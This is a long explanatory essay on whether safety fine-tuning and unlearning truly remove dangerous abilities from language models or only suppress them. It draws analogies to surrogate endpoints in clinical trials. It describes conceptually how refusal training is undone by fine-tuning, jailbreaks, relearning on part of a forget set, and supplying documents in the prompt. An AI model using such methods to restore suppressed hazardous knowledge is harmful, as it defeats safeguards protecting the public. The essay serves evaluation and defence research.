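# Telling whether safety fine-tuning removes a behaviour or only hides it

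## What safety fine-tuning does, and what removal would mean

Safety fine-tuning is extra training meant to stop a large language model from doing something harmful, such as answering questions about dangerous biology. It comes after the main training, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text. Developers usually argue that it worked by showing that the model refuses dangerous requests, that a filter blocks its answers, or that it fails a test of dangerous knowledge. But someone deciding whether to release the model needs to know whether the ability is gone or a determined person could bring it back. In medical terms, refusal is a surrogate endpoint, a convenient measure that stands in for the true endpoint, the outcome people care about.

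Two models could refuse the same 99% of dangerous biology questions for different reasons. Model A learned the material and its developer then trained it to refuse, while Model B never learned the material and declines because it doesn't know the answers. Their transcripts look alike. The other 1% might reveal the difference, since Model A would answer correctly where Model B could only guess, but a developer could also train Model A to give plausible wrong answers when it doesn't refuse. Asking more ordinary questions is therefore a poor way to tell the models apart. Doing so would require disguising the requests, inspecting the models' inner workings, or training both a little further to see which picks up the biology faster.

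### What the training changes

A language model is a long calculation, and its weights (or parameters) are the billions of adjustable numbers in it. During pretraining, the developer runs text through the model and nudges the weights after each batch so that the model predicts the next word a little better. Facts, grammar and skills end up mixed together in the same numbers, so nobody can find the numbers that hold one fact and clear them. Deleting something from a model is therefore unlike deleting a row from a database, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*.

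Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights in the same way as pretraining, but on far less text, chosen for a purpose. In refusal training, the developer trains the model on dangerous requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing. The resulting changes may be shallow. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of capabilities that stay as they were. An output filter is a separate program that checks what the model produces and blocks whatever looks dangerous. It leaves the weights unchanged, so it protects only while the model's output passes through it.

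Unlearning is a more ambitious kind of further training. The developer specifies a forget set, the material the model should lose, and a retain set, the material it should keep. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), sorts the methods by their designers' aims. Some designers aim for removal, where the information or mechanism behind a behaviour is no longer in the weights. Their main tool is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by raising the model's error on the forget set, while a second term in the objective holds down the error on the retain set. Other designers aim only for suppression, where the behaviour stops appearing but its source remains. They may train the model to reply "I don't know" or give wrong answers, or they may push its internal activity towards a random direction whenever the forbidden subject comes up.

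A method intended to remove material may only suppress it. Ren and colleagues argue that gradient ascent also mostly suppresses, citing experiments in which a question from the forget set is placed next to an ordinary question and the treated model fails at both. Losing the material would not explain the failure on the ordinary question. The model probably still recognises the forbidden material, and this recognition triggers the bad answers.

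Refusal training acts on a model's disposition, which is what it tends to do when nobody pushes it. Capability is what it can do when pushed. European regulators use a similar distinction. According to a summary by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice calls for AI companies to examine a model's "propensities" as well as its capabilities. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) further divides capabilities into latent ones, which prompting or steering can bring out, and absent ones, which a model can acquire only through training. This seems to match the difference between Model A and Model B, but some cases are hard to classify. If a treated model regains its knowledge of virology after brief training on another subject, the ability counts as absent because recovering it took training, even though that training contained no virology. Classifying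 this case requires a definition of removal that goes beyond what prompts can bring out, and researchers have proposed several conflicting ones.

### Removal as the absence of information

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives the strictest definition of removal. Its example is the fact that the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded in 1948. The definition compares our world with one that is identical except that the WHO was founded in 1949, and where a model is trained and treated by the same procedure. The treatment has removed the fact if the final weights in the two worlds do not differ predictably. They will differ somewhat because training involves chance, but none of the difference can be due to the founding year.

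In symbols, let Y be the answer, θ the weights after the original training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal requires

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

Here, I stands for mutual information, the amount by which seeing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is defined as I(U(θ); Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | U(θ)), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before the weights are examined and H(Y | U(θ)) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. When the answer is equally likely to be either of two years, the uncertainty is one bit. If any method of reading the weights reduces that uncertainty, the fact is still in them.

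This rules out many treatments that would pass an ordinary test. Suppose a treatment taught the model to give the wrong year every time. The model would score zero on the question, but its weights would still hold the whole bit of information, because anyone who knew about the treatment could reverse the answer.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) gives a different kind of toy example. The model has a single weight, which starts at zero. The harmful lesson is a label, either +1 or −1, and one training step moves the weight slightly towards it. Every harmless example after that shrinks the weight by a fixed fraction. With a step size of 0.1 and fifty harmless examples, the weight finishes at about 0.0005 or −0.0005. The output is then almost identical to that of a model that never saw the label, but the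 sign of the weight still reveals the label with certainty, provided the weight isn't rounded to zero. Ordinary training has therefore suppressed the harmful lesson without removing it, even though nobody tried to hide anything.

Deeb and Roger apply the informational definition only to facts that nobody could practically guess. A model that knows roughly what the WHO is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, and no treatment could remove that ability without removing much other knowledge. Their test of the definition, which checks whether retraining on some of the lost facts brings back others, is also hard to extend to skills such as programming, which does not break up into independent facts. The definition may also be too strict, since Deeb and Roger concede that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach. They prefer the stricter standard because "hard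 enough" is difficult to verify, and people who have tried to verify it have tended to overestimate how well a model resists attack. In their own experiments, fine-tuning on some of the supposedly removed facts brought accuracy on the others back to at least 88% of what the untreated model could reach.

### Removal as likeness to a model that never learned

Another definition takes Model B as its measure. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the word "unlearning" should apply only where the treated model is indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one that a developer trained from scratch without the forget set. Because training involves chance, retraining many times would give a spread of slightly different models. *Exact* unlearning requires the treated model to come from that same spread. *Approximate* unlearning allows a gap:

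Dist(treated, retrained) ≤ τ,

where Dist is some measure of distance between the two spreads and τ is the tolerance. One popular version bounds what any test could reveal. For every possible test, the chance that the treated model gives a positive result can be at most e^ε times the chance for the retrained model, plus a small δ, and the same must hold the other way round. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no test could come out positive more than about 10.5% more often, in relative terms, for one than for the other.

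On this view, a lower score on the forbidden subject is not always better. A model that never saw the forget set will still get some answers partly right, from general knowledge or luck, and will get about a quarter right on a test with four options. A treated model that refuses everything, or scores well below chance, does not resemble that model. Yoon and colleagues therefore exclude refusal training, output filters and the suppression of particular answers from the term. They say these methods have a different aim and need different tests, not that they are useless.

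The comparison needs a precise forget set, though, and safety goals are rarely specific enough to define one. For example, "forget bomb-making" could mean losing only the step-by-step instructions, or also the chemistry behind them. Yoon and colleagues argue that this is a policy question that deleting data cannot settle.

A model can match the retrained model perfectly and still produce what the removal was meant to prevent, which is why Bogen and colleagues put "gold standard", a term the field often uses for retraining, in quotation marks. A developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and still get a model that draws something very like Spiderman, because models combine what they have learned elsewhere. Similarly, a model that never read a dangerous biology paper could work out part of its contents from textbooks. That model would meet the comparative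 definition, since the retrained model can do the same, but it might still be unsafe.

Yoon and colleagues also leave open whether distance is measured in weights or behaviour, and the two measures can give very different results. To find out how different, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) built something close to Models A and B in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small model on equal parts English and Korean text, and a second model of the same design on English only. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on texts in both languages, until the two models' outputs almost matched. As a control, they trained a model with random starting weights to copy the same outputs.

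All three now behaved alike. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned each of them on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned Korean quickly, while the copy that had started blank learned about as slowly as the English-only model. The two copies had learned from the same teacher but started with different weights, so the head start must have come from what the bilingual model's weights already held. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with multiplication and division in place of Korean.

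The models were tiny by current standards (100 million weights in the language experiment), and Korean is much more to unlearn than a chapter of virology. But the experiment tested unlearning under ideal conditions, because it had a model never trained on Korean to copy, and real developers have no equivalent. Even a nearly perfect copy did not fully remove the Korean, though a definition that compares only outputs would have counted it as removed.

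### Removal as the cost of relearning

The result suggests a more practical definition: an ability is gone if bringing it back costs about as much as teaching it to a model that never had it. Rosati and colleagues supply the notation. Fix a level of error ε that counts as success, and let τ(θ) be the smallest number of training steps that takes a model with weights θ down to that level. (This τ counts steps and has nothing to do with the tolerance above.) Removal then means

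τ(treated) ≈ τ(never trained).

An attacker can choose among many ways of training, so τ has to refer to the one that takes the least effort. Lee and colleagues follow this rule by retraining at several learning rates and keeping the worst result for the defender.

The practical definition is useful because it applies to skills as well as facts and measures how much work an attacker would have to do. But it requires a never-trained model for comparison. Deeb and Roger argue that without a reliable baseline, nobody can tell whether recovery in a given number of steps means that the information was hidden or that the model learned it from scratch.

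They also notice that the measure can go wrong in the other direction, because some treatments aim directly at making fine-tuning slow. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They filtered it out of the pretraining text and, during the same pretraining, added steps of gradient ascent to suppress it. A one-billion-parameter model then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. Under the practical definition, the knowledge would easily count as removed. This is a good result for a defender, but the factor of 20 can't measure how absent the knowledge is, because the model trained with filtering alone had never learned it from those texts. The factor measures resistance to learning, which a model could in principle have while still containing the information.

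A model with no information about a task may still learn it quickly. Rosati and colleagues show this with a model that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, and is trained to return the input unchanged. If either weight is zero, the output is always zero and carries no information about the right answer. When a = 0 and b = 1, a single training step produces perfect performance. When both weights are zero, training never changes them, because the size of each weight's adjustment is proportional to the other weight.

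Real models are much more complicated, and the example proves only that no general guarantee exists. Still, the mechanism in the one-step case is plausible. The input already contained everything the task needed, and the model lacked only the last connection. A language model that knows a lot of general biology may be in a similar position with the dangerous part. Relearning that part could then take as much training as learning it for the first time, as the practical definition requires, and both could take little.

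So the three definitions differ in kind. For a single unguessable fact, such as a date or a measured quantity, the informational definition seems right, since an attacker who lacks the fact gains nothing from a model that lacks it too. For a skill or a broad field of knowledge, the best available standard is how much training the treated model needs to relearn it, compared with a model that was never trained on it, provided nobody has also made the treated model artificially hard to train. Similarity of outputs is the weakest standard, and many published evaluations do not test even that. According to Yoon and colleagues, the most common sign of success is that the model fails to give the right answers about the forget set, often with no retrained model for comparison.

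### Who might try to bring the ability back

How much this matters depends on what access an attacker has. Users of a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, have the least. They can only type prompts and read answers, so to get past a refusal they must find a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what it was trained to refuse. Besides training the model, the developer can screen requests, filter answers, close accounts and fix weaknesses as they are discovered. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in this way across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that no single failure defeats them all.

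Against such an attacker, suppression may be enough. If no prompt that people can find brings out the knowledge, and the filters catch most of what slips through, it matters little in practice that the knowledge is still in the weights. Ren and colleagues take this view of many commercial uses, as long as the model does not reproduce the material "under expected usage conditions". That condition matters a great deal for misuse, because attackers use prompts that nobody expected.

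A customer of a fine-tuning service has more access to the model. Some companies let customers upload examples, train a private copy of the model on them, and run that copy on the company's machines. The customer can change the weights this way but never sees them. Refusal training is fragile under this kind of access. Rosati and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the customer doesn't intend it to. The company can still inspect the uploaded examples and filter the new copy's output, so suppression remains somewhat useful, but safety depends more on the company's screening and less on the model.

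Suppressing a behaviour gives almost no protection against people who hold the weights themselves, whether the developer published them or someone stole them. These people can run the model without filters, and nobody can close their account or recall the copies. IISD, a policy institute, notes in its summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 that misuse of models with published weights is especially hard to prevent or trace. Anyone with the weights can also try different training methods in private until one works. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers could consistently undo earlier attempts at tamper-proof safeguards within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often fewer. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that, among a range of unlearning methods, some slowed relearning but none prevented it once the attacker was persistent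 enough.

Fine-tuning a model on dangerous material can help an attacker even though they must already have that material. They could gather published papers in a field without understanding them, then use the model to interpret them. Fine-tuning can also give the attacker facts they never had, as in Deeb and Roger's experiments, where training on one part of the forget set brought back the rest. But an attacker who only wants a single fact, and already has it to train on, has little need of the model.

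The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) arranges these differences into levels. At the lowest, behavioural suppression holds under standard conditions against people who can only send prompts. In the middle, the model's internal trace of the material is weaker but still present. The highest is "true forgetting", equivalence to a model that never saw the forget set, which the survey says holds against every attacker, including one with the weights. The account of the lowest level matches the evidence well, but the claim for the highest is too strong, because someone with the weights can always train a model on material it never saw, given enough data and compute.

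An attacker may not even need to teach the model the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of the text they used to train their models. These models are about as close to Model B as researchers have come in this field, but they could still use such information when it was placed in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Adding another safeguard to the filtering helped against this, but none of the defences they tried held up when the attacker combined fine-tuning with documents in the prompt.

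## How medicine tests a surrogate endpoint

Finding out whether anyone could bring an ability back takes time and skill, so developers usually report how often a model refuses instead. Medical researchers are also tempted to use an easier measure. Showing that a heart drug saves lives may take thousands of patients and several years, while a heart monitor gives a reading in a day. Researchers call a measurable sign like this reading a marker, and they often use one as a surrogate endpoint, meaning a substitute for the outcome they care about. Since the 1980s, statisticians have developed methods for checking whether a marker is a good substitute. Some plausible markers had failed badly, so these checks were needed.

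### The arrhythmia trial

The best-known failure of a surrogate endpoint involved extra heartbeats. Many people who survive a heart attack later have premature beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and these people are more likely to die suddenly. Suppressing the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this idea with the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine.

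*Preliminary report* (1989) describes a trial that recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour but few or no symptoms. Before the main comparison, the investigators tested whether any of the drugs worked for each patient. By the end of March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 patients, and one of the drugs had suppressed the arrhythmia in 1,727 of them (75%). Only these patients, who had all responded well on the surrogate endpoint, went on to the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo.

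After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The drugs had even increased deaths from arrhythmia, which doctors hoped they would prevent: 33 patients taking them died of an arrhythmia or survived a cardiac arrest, against 9 on placebo. The result surprised the trial's safety board, according to an editorial from the time, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. The investigators stopped giving both drugs. NEJM Journal Watch reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The investigators continued with moricizine in patients at higher risk, but ended that part early too because too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug and a long-term benefit looked unlikely, according to *The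 Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992).

The extra heartbeats were a warning sign, and the drugs did suppress them. The mistake was to assume that suppressing them would also remove the danger.

American and European regulators approved the diabetes drug rosiglitazone in 1999 and 2000 because it lowered blood sugar. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022) describes later research, including a trial that followed 4,447 patients for six years. Adding the drug to standard treatment did not reduce patients' cardiovascular risk. It put more of them in hospital with heart failure, and it may have caused more heart attacks. European regulators took it off the market in 2010.

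These were extreme cases, but surrogate endpoints also tend to overstate the benefits of treatments in general. Ciani and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which trials with surrogate outcomes reported benefits an estimated 46% larger than trials that measured outcomes patients care about, with a range of uncertainty from 5% to 104%. Some of the gap may come from differences in the treatments or patients, since the analysis compared different trials.

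### What a single trial can show

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice published the first formal test of a surrogate endpoint. Let Z be the treatment (1 for patients who get it, 0 for the others), S the surrogate endpoint and T the true endpoint. Prentice's central requirement is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

Once we know a patient's marker, knowing which treatment they had should tell us nothing more about how they will fare. The heart drugs fail this test. Someone predicting deaths from the heart monitor alone would have expected fewer among patients on the drugs, and would have predicted more accurately by also knowing who was taking them.

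Prentice also required that the treatment affect both endpoints and that the surrogate be related to the true endpoint. Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, show how to check all this with three equations fitted to the patients in a trial:

S = constant + αZ + error

T = constant + βZ + error

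T = constant + β_S Z + γS + error

Here α is the treatment's effect on the surrogate S, and β is its total effect on the true endpoint T. In the third equation, which splits up that total effect, γ is the difference in T associated with one extra unit of S among patients on the same treatment, and β_S is the treatment effect left over. A surrogate passes if α, β and γ are all nonzero and β_S is zero.

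No trial can prove that β_S is exactly zero. A small trial may fail to detect a leftover effect, which makes a weak study look like a success. In a large trial, almost any real surrogate would fail, because treatments rarely work entirely through one marker. Causation is also a problem, because the trial randomises who gets the treatment but not whose marker improves. Sturdier patients may have both better markers and longer lives, in which case γ partly measures sturdiness. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) points out that randomisation doesn't prevent this, because researchers measure the surrogate after treatment has begun.

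In 1992 Freedman and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail test with a measure of degree. Their proportion of treatment effect explained, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint* sets out, is

PTE = 1 − β_S/β.

It equals 1 if the surrogate statistically accounts for the whole effect and 0 if it accounts for none of it. An invented trial with six patients shows how the calculation works. The surrogate marker is the improvement in points on a blood test, and the true endpoint is months of good health.

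| Patient | Treatment | Marker (points) | Good health (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Placebo | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | Placebo | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | Placebo | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | Drug | 3 | 11 |
| 5 | Drug | 4 | 10 |
| 6 | Drug | 5 | 15 |

The marker averages 2 points on placebo and 4 on the drug, so α = 2. Patients average 7 months of good health on placebo and 12 on the drug, so β = 5. Within each group, patients with one more point on the marker average two more months of good health, so γ = 2. The two-point gain in the marker therefore accounts for 2 × 2 = 4 of the five months. This leaves one month, so PTE = 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, and the marker seems to explain 80% of the benefit.

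Despite its name, the PTE isn't a true proportion. Suppose the drug also had a side effect that reduced each treated patient's benefit by three months. The total benefit would fall to two months, but the marker would still account for four, so the surrogate would "explain" 200% of the effect. If the side effect reduced the benefit by five months, the total would be zero and the PTE would be undefined, even though a drug with no overall benefit is just what a surrogate should help detect. Negative values also occur in practice. *Individual-level surrogacy of MRI lesions for disease severity in RRMS* reports values from −0.12 to 0.58 in one set of analyses of brain lesions as a surrogate for the severity of multiple sclerosis.

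### What many trials can show

Another limitation, which no formula can fix, is that a single trial tests only one treatment, while a surrogate is meant for judging the next one. In 2000 Buyse and colleagues proposed combining many trials to examine two kinds of association. Individual-level association is whether patients with better markers do better than others on the same treatment. Trial-level association is whether treatments that improve the marker more also improve the true endpoint more.

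Each has its own R², a number between 0 and 1 that gives the share of variation in one quantity that another accounts for. In the six-patient trial, the individual-level R² is 0.57, so the marker accounts for 57% of the variation in good health among patients on the same treatment. For the trial level, let ΔS and ΔT be a treatment's effects on the surrogate and the true endpoint. In its simplest form,

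R²_trial = 1 − (variation in ΔT left after using ΔS to predict it) / (total variation in ΔT).

Now suppose that the six patients came from trial B in a set of five, each of which tested a different drug.

| Trial | Effect on marker, ΔS (points) | Effect on good health, ΔT (months) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 9 |
| E | 5 | −2 |

The drugs in the first four trials all work in the same way. The average effect across these trials is 5.5 months, and the squared differences from that average add up to 25. The best-fitting line is ΔT = 2.2 × ΔS, and the squared differences from the line add up to 0.8. So R²_trial = 1 − 0.8/25, or about 0.97, which is a close to perfect fit.

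The drug in trial E works differently. It improved the marker by five points, more than any of the other drugs did. The line predicts a gain of eleven months, but patients on the drug lost two months. With all five trials included, R²_trial falls to about 0.02. Nobody could have predicted this from the data in trial B, which gave a PTE of 0.8, because they contain nothing about the drug in trial E.

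A real analysis also has to allow for the uncertainty in each trial's results, and it usually has few trials to work with. For example, Vilaca, Schini and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD*, combined data on 122,235 people from 22 trials to see whether osteoporosis drugs that increase bone density at the hip also prevent fractures. With density measured after two years, R²_trial was 0.73 for fractures of the spine but only 0.41 for fractures of the hip. The range of uncertainty for the hip ran from 0.02 to 0.65 despite the large number of participants, because each trial counts as a single data point at this level and only 14 trials could contribute to that estimate.

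The minimum acceptable R²_trial is partly a matter of convention. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* (Kemp and Prasad, 2017) describes the rule of a German institute that assesses treatments. The institute regards a surrogate as proven only if the correlation R is at least 0.85 even at the low end of its range of uncertainty, and as disproven if R is at most 0.7 at the high end. Kemp and Prasad call these cut-offs arbitrary but useful. They also note that an R of 0.7, which sounds impressive, means that the surrogate accounts for only 49% of the variation in survival.

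The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the marker from which we can expect any benefit to patients. To find it, researchers draw the line through the past trials and add a band that should contain 95% of future ones. The threshold is the marker effect at which the whole band first lies on the side of benefit. For trials A to D it is about 1.5 points. A similar drug that improved the marker by one point would fall short, even though the drug in trial A did just that and gave its patients two extra months. For bone density after two years, Vilaca and colleagues put the threshold at a gain of 1.43 percentage points over placebo for spine fractures and 3.07 for hip fractures.

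Kemp and Prasad object that researchers can try many thresholds until one happens to fit. This objection is stronger against a threshold picked by trial and error than against one calculated from the band. But a calculated threshold still depends on which trials are used. If we calculated it from trials A to D, the drug in trial E would clear it easily.

### The same patient with and without treatment

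All these methods compare treated patients with other people. Ideally, we would compare each patient with the same patient untreated. Write S(1) and T(1) for a patient's marker and outcome with treatment, and S(0) and T(0) for the same patient's marker and outcome without it. In 2002 Frangakis and Rubin used this idea to define a principal surrogate. Among patients whose marker the treatment would leave unchanged, it must also make no difference to the outcome. In terms of averages, for every marker value s,

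E[T(1) − T(0) | S(1) = S(0) = s] = 0.

This deals with the problem of sturdier patients by comparing people with themselves. But Weir and Taylor (2022) explain in *Informed decision‐making* that each patient has two potential outcomes and a trial reveals only one. Researchers must therefore guess which patients' markers the treatment would have left unchanged, using assumptions they can't fully check against the data.

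The definition also covers only patients whose marker stays the same, but we want to make predictions about those whose marker changes. According to *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017), Pearl and Bareinboim showed that a marker can meet the definition and still predict the treatment's effect poorly. *Principal causal effect identification and surrogate endpoint evaluation by multiple trials* (2015) gives an example in which a principal surrogate from one trial misleads researchers in the next, although the treatment has the same effect on each type of patient in both trials.

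The worst outcome is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the marker, a better marker is associated with better health, and the treatment still harms patients. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues list three ways this can happen. The treatment may cause harm that doesn't involve the marker and outweighs the benefit. Something else, such as general health, may explain why the marker and the outcome are correlated. Or the treatment may improve the marker in some people while the marker affects health in others.

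The last of these is the hardest to picture, so imagine 100 patients on a drug that affects their health only through the marker. In 60 of them, the drug raises the marker by one point, but their health doesn't depend on the marker. In the other 40, it lowers the marker by one point, and each of them loses a month of good health. The average marker has risen by 0.2 points, and a higher marker is good for patients on average, but the drug has helped no one and harmed 40 people. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that the paradox can therefore occur even under the very strict rule that the treatment must act only through the surrogate.

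Data from many trials offer the best protection. From the spread of past results, researchers can estimate the chance that the treatment in the next trial will improve the marker but worsen the outcome, P(ΔS > 0 and ΔT < 0). Shafie Khorassani and colleagues show that this chance depends on the size of the effects on the marker and the outcome, as well as on how strongly those effects are correlated. If the benefits are tiny, even a strong correlation leaves a real risk of harm.

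### Treating the marker instead of the disease

Statistics can show that a surrogate failed without showing why. Thomas Fleming and David DeMets gave the standard explanation in a 1996 article, *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*. They described four possibilities:

- The marker accompanies the disease but plays no part in the harm it does.
- The disease does harm in several ways, and the treatment blocks only the one that involves the marker.
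- The treatment works in a way that the marker doesn't register.
- The treatment has other effects that are unrelated to the disease.

*Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives two examples of how a surrogate can mislead. In trials of a hormone treatment for prostate cancer, high doses shrank tumours and slowed the disease, but patients on a low dose or a placebo lived longer, almost certainly because the drug damaged the heart. In contrast, a drug for a rare immune disorder protected patients well against serious infections but did not change the expected laboratory markers, so a trial that relied on those markers would have missed the benefit.

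The first possibility matters most for judging AI models, because it means a treatment can change the marker without affecting the disease. For example, a high temperature is good evidence of infection, and an antibiotic that kills the bacteria will bring it down. Paracetamol also brings it down, but the bacteria go on multiplying, so a normal temperature after taking paracetamol doesn't show that the infection has gone. Training a model to refuse may work like paracetamol, because it rewards the same behaviour that the developer then measures.

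### Valid for which treatment, and as evidence of what

The same fall in temperature can therefore be good evidence of recovery after one drug and poor evidence after another. Medical guidance applies this caution even to the best surrogates, such as blood pressure. In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) cite evidence from 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants that drugs that lowered blood pressure more also prevented more strokes, heart failure and deaths. But they say that researchers need further evidence before assuming the same for a procedure that lowers blood pressure by cutting off nerves to the kidneys.

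How well a surrogate works also depends on the disease. Cancer researchers often measure progression-free survival, the time until a tumour grows past a set limit or the patient dies. According to the Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025), this measure predicts overall survival very well in advanced colorectal cancer and poorly in breast cancer. In 2008 American regulators approved the drug bevacizumab for a type of advanced breast cancer because it extended progression-free survival by 5.9 months. Later trials found that patients on the drug lived no longer and had more side effects, and the regulators withdrew that approval in 2011. Good surrogates are also less common than their wide use suggests. Kemp and Prasad cite a review of 65 pairings of a surrogate with survival in cancer, which found a strong correlation in only 23%.

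Bone density has passed a test of this kind, at least in part. Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, asked whether it worked equally well for drugs that slow bone loss and drugs that build bone. R²_trial for spine fractures was 0.78 for the drugs that slow bone loss and 0.73 for all drugs together, with density measured after two years. These results are encouraging, but only two of the 14 trials behind the 0.73 tested anything other than drugs that slow bone loss. In December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted bone density as a validated surrogate, after a project that began in 2013. The FDA's announcement (2025) covers only the percentage change at the hip after 24 months, measured with one type of scan, in late-stage trials for women past menopause who have osteoporosis and are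 at risk of fractures.

Whether a surrogate endpoint is valid also depends on the claim it is used to support, as HIV treatment shows. Modern drugs can reduce the virus in a patient's blood until standard tests no longer detect it. This is excellent evidence that the treatment is working and that the patient will stay healthy while taking it, but poor evidence of a cure, because the virus also lies dormant in long-lived immune cells, where the drugs can't reach it and a blood test doesn't show it. To test for a cure, doctors stop the drugs under close supervision and watch whether the virus comes back, which it usually does within weeks. Even this test can mislead if it ends too soon. One child in Mississippi, who began treatment shortly after birth, went more than two years without drugs or detectable virus before the virus returned in 2014.

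A model that refuses dangerous requests is like a patient with undetectable virus: the good result may last only until someone undoes the treatment.

### Approving first and confirming later

Sometimes patients can't wait for a surrogate to be proven. In 1992, during the HIV epidemic, the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope*, the company must then run a further trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA may withdraw approval if it doesn't.

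This bargain is sensible if the second half happens, but often it doesn't. Kemp and Prasad describe 36 cancer drugs that regulators approved on surrogate endpoints, some through the accelerated route and some through the ordinary one. After a median of 4.4 years, five had helped patients live longer in a randomised trial, 18 had failed to, and the effect of the other 13 on survival was still unknown. Seventeen of the 18 failures had no clear benefit for quality of life either, and regulators had withdrawn only one of those 17.

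The starting evidence for a surrogate can also be weak. In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because it cleared deposits of a protein called amyloid from the brain. The Institute for Progress notes that several large trials had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow mental decline. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted payment for aducanumab, which later left the market.

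In a review of trials published in 2005 and 2006, only about a third of those with a surrogate as their main outcome discussed whether it was valid. Two sets of reporting rules from 2024 aim to make surrogate endpoints harder to overlook. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, by Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), covers the plans that researchers write before a trial starts, and CONSORT-Surrogate covers the reports they write afterwards.

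Under CONSORT-Surrogate, researchers should say in the abstract that their main outcome is a surrogate and name the outcome it stands in for. They should explain why they chose it and give the evidence that it is valid for this treatment, disease and group of patients, or say that there is none. At the end, they should say whether the trial was large and long enough to reveal harms, and how they plan to check the result against the true endpoint. They should also report whether they told participants, before enrolment, that the trial would measure a surrogate. Manyara and colleagues could not find a published report that did this well, so they adapted an example from a trial plan.

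The rules only require researchers to be open about their surrogate, so a researcher can follow them all and still use a bad one. But most of the rules would be easy to apply to AI. A developer could state that a refusal rate is a surrogate, name the kind of recovery it is meant to predict, and cite any evidence that it predicts this for the training method used.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it breaks

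AI researchers have one advantage over doctors, which is that they can copy a model exactly. They can treat one copy, leave another alone and put the same questions to both. For each question they see both S(1) and S(0), the comparison that Frangakis and Rubin needed and no patient can provide. They can also use a fresh copy for each attempt to bring a behaviour back, and they often have a result within hours or days. A patient who stops taking HIV drugs, by contrast, takes a real risk. However, an untreated copy can't stand in for a model that never learned the material.

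The comparison with medicine is weaker for predicting future cases. A doctor who relies on past trials assumes that the next patients will be broadly like the last ones. Diseases do change, and HIV can become resistant to a drug, but attackers can study published results and deliberately look for a way around the safety training. A surrogate that predicted recovery under last year's attacks may fail against a method invented in response to those results. The true endpoint is also harder to establish than death or a fracture. Researchers can show that an ability is recoverable by bringing it back, but if they fail, they have shown only that their own methods didn't work.

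Conditional approval doesn't carry over well either, because it depends on the regulator's power to withdraw a drug that turns out not to work. A developer can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights it has published.

Medicine also mostly deals in averages. A drug that helps 99 patients in 100 is usually a very good drug, and a surrogate that predicts its average benefit has done its job. Now suppose that researchers try 100 attacks on a treated model. Ninety-nine recover nothing, and one recovers 90% of the missing ability. The average recovery is 0.9%, which looks like a success. But since attackers can choose their method, the number that matters is the largest:

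worst case = max over attacks a of R(a),

where R(a) is the share of the ability that attack a recovers, and the attacks are those that a realistic attacker could afford. Here the worst case is 90%, and once someone publishes the attack that achieved it, everyone else can use it too.

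## Refusal rates, output filters and what jailbreaks recover

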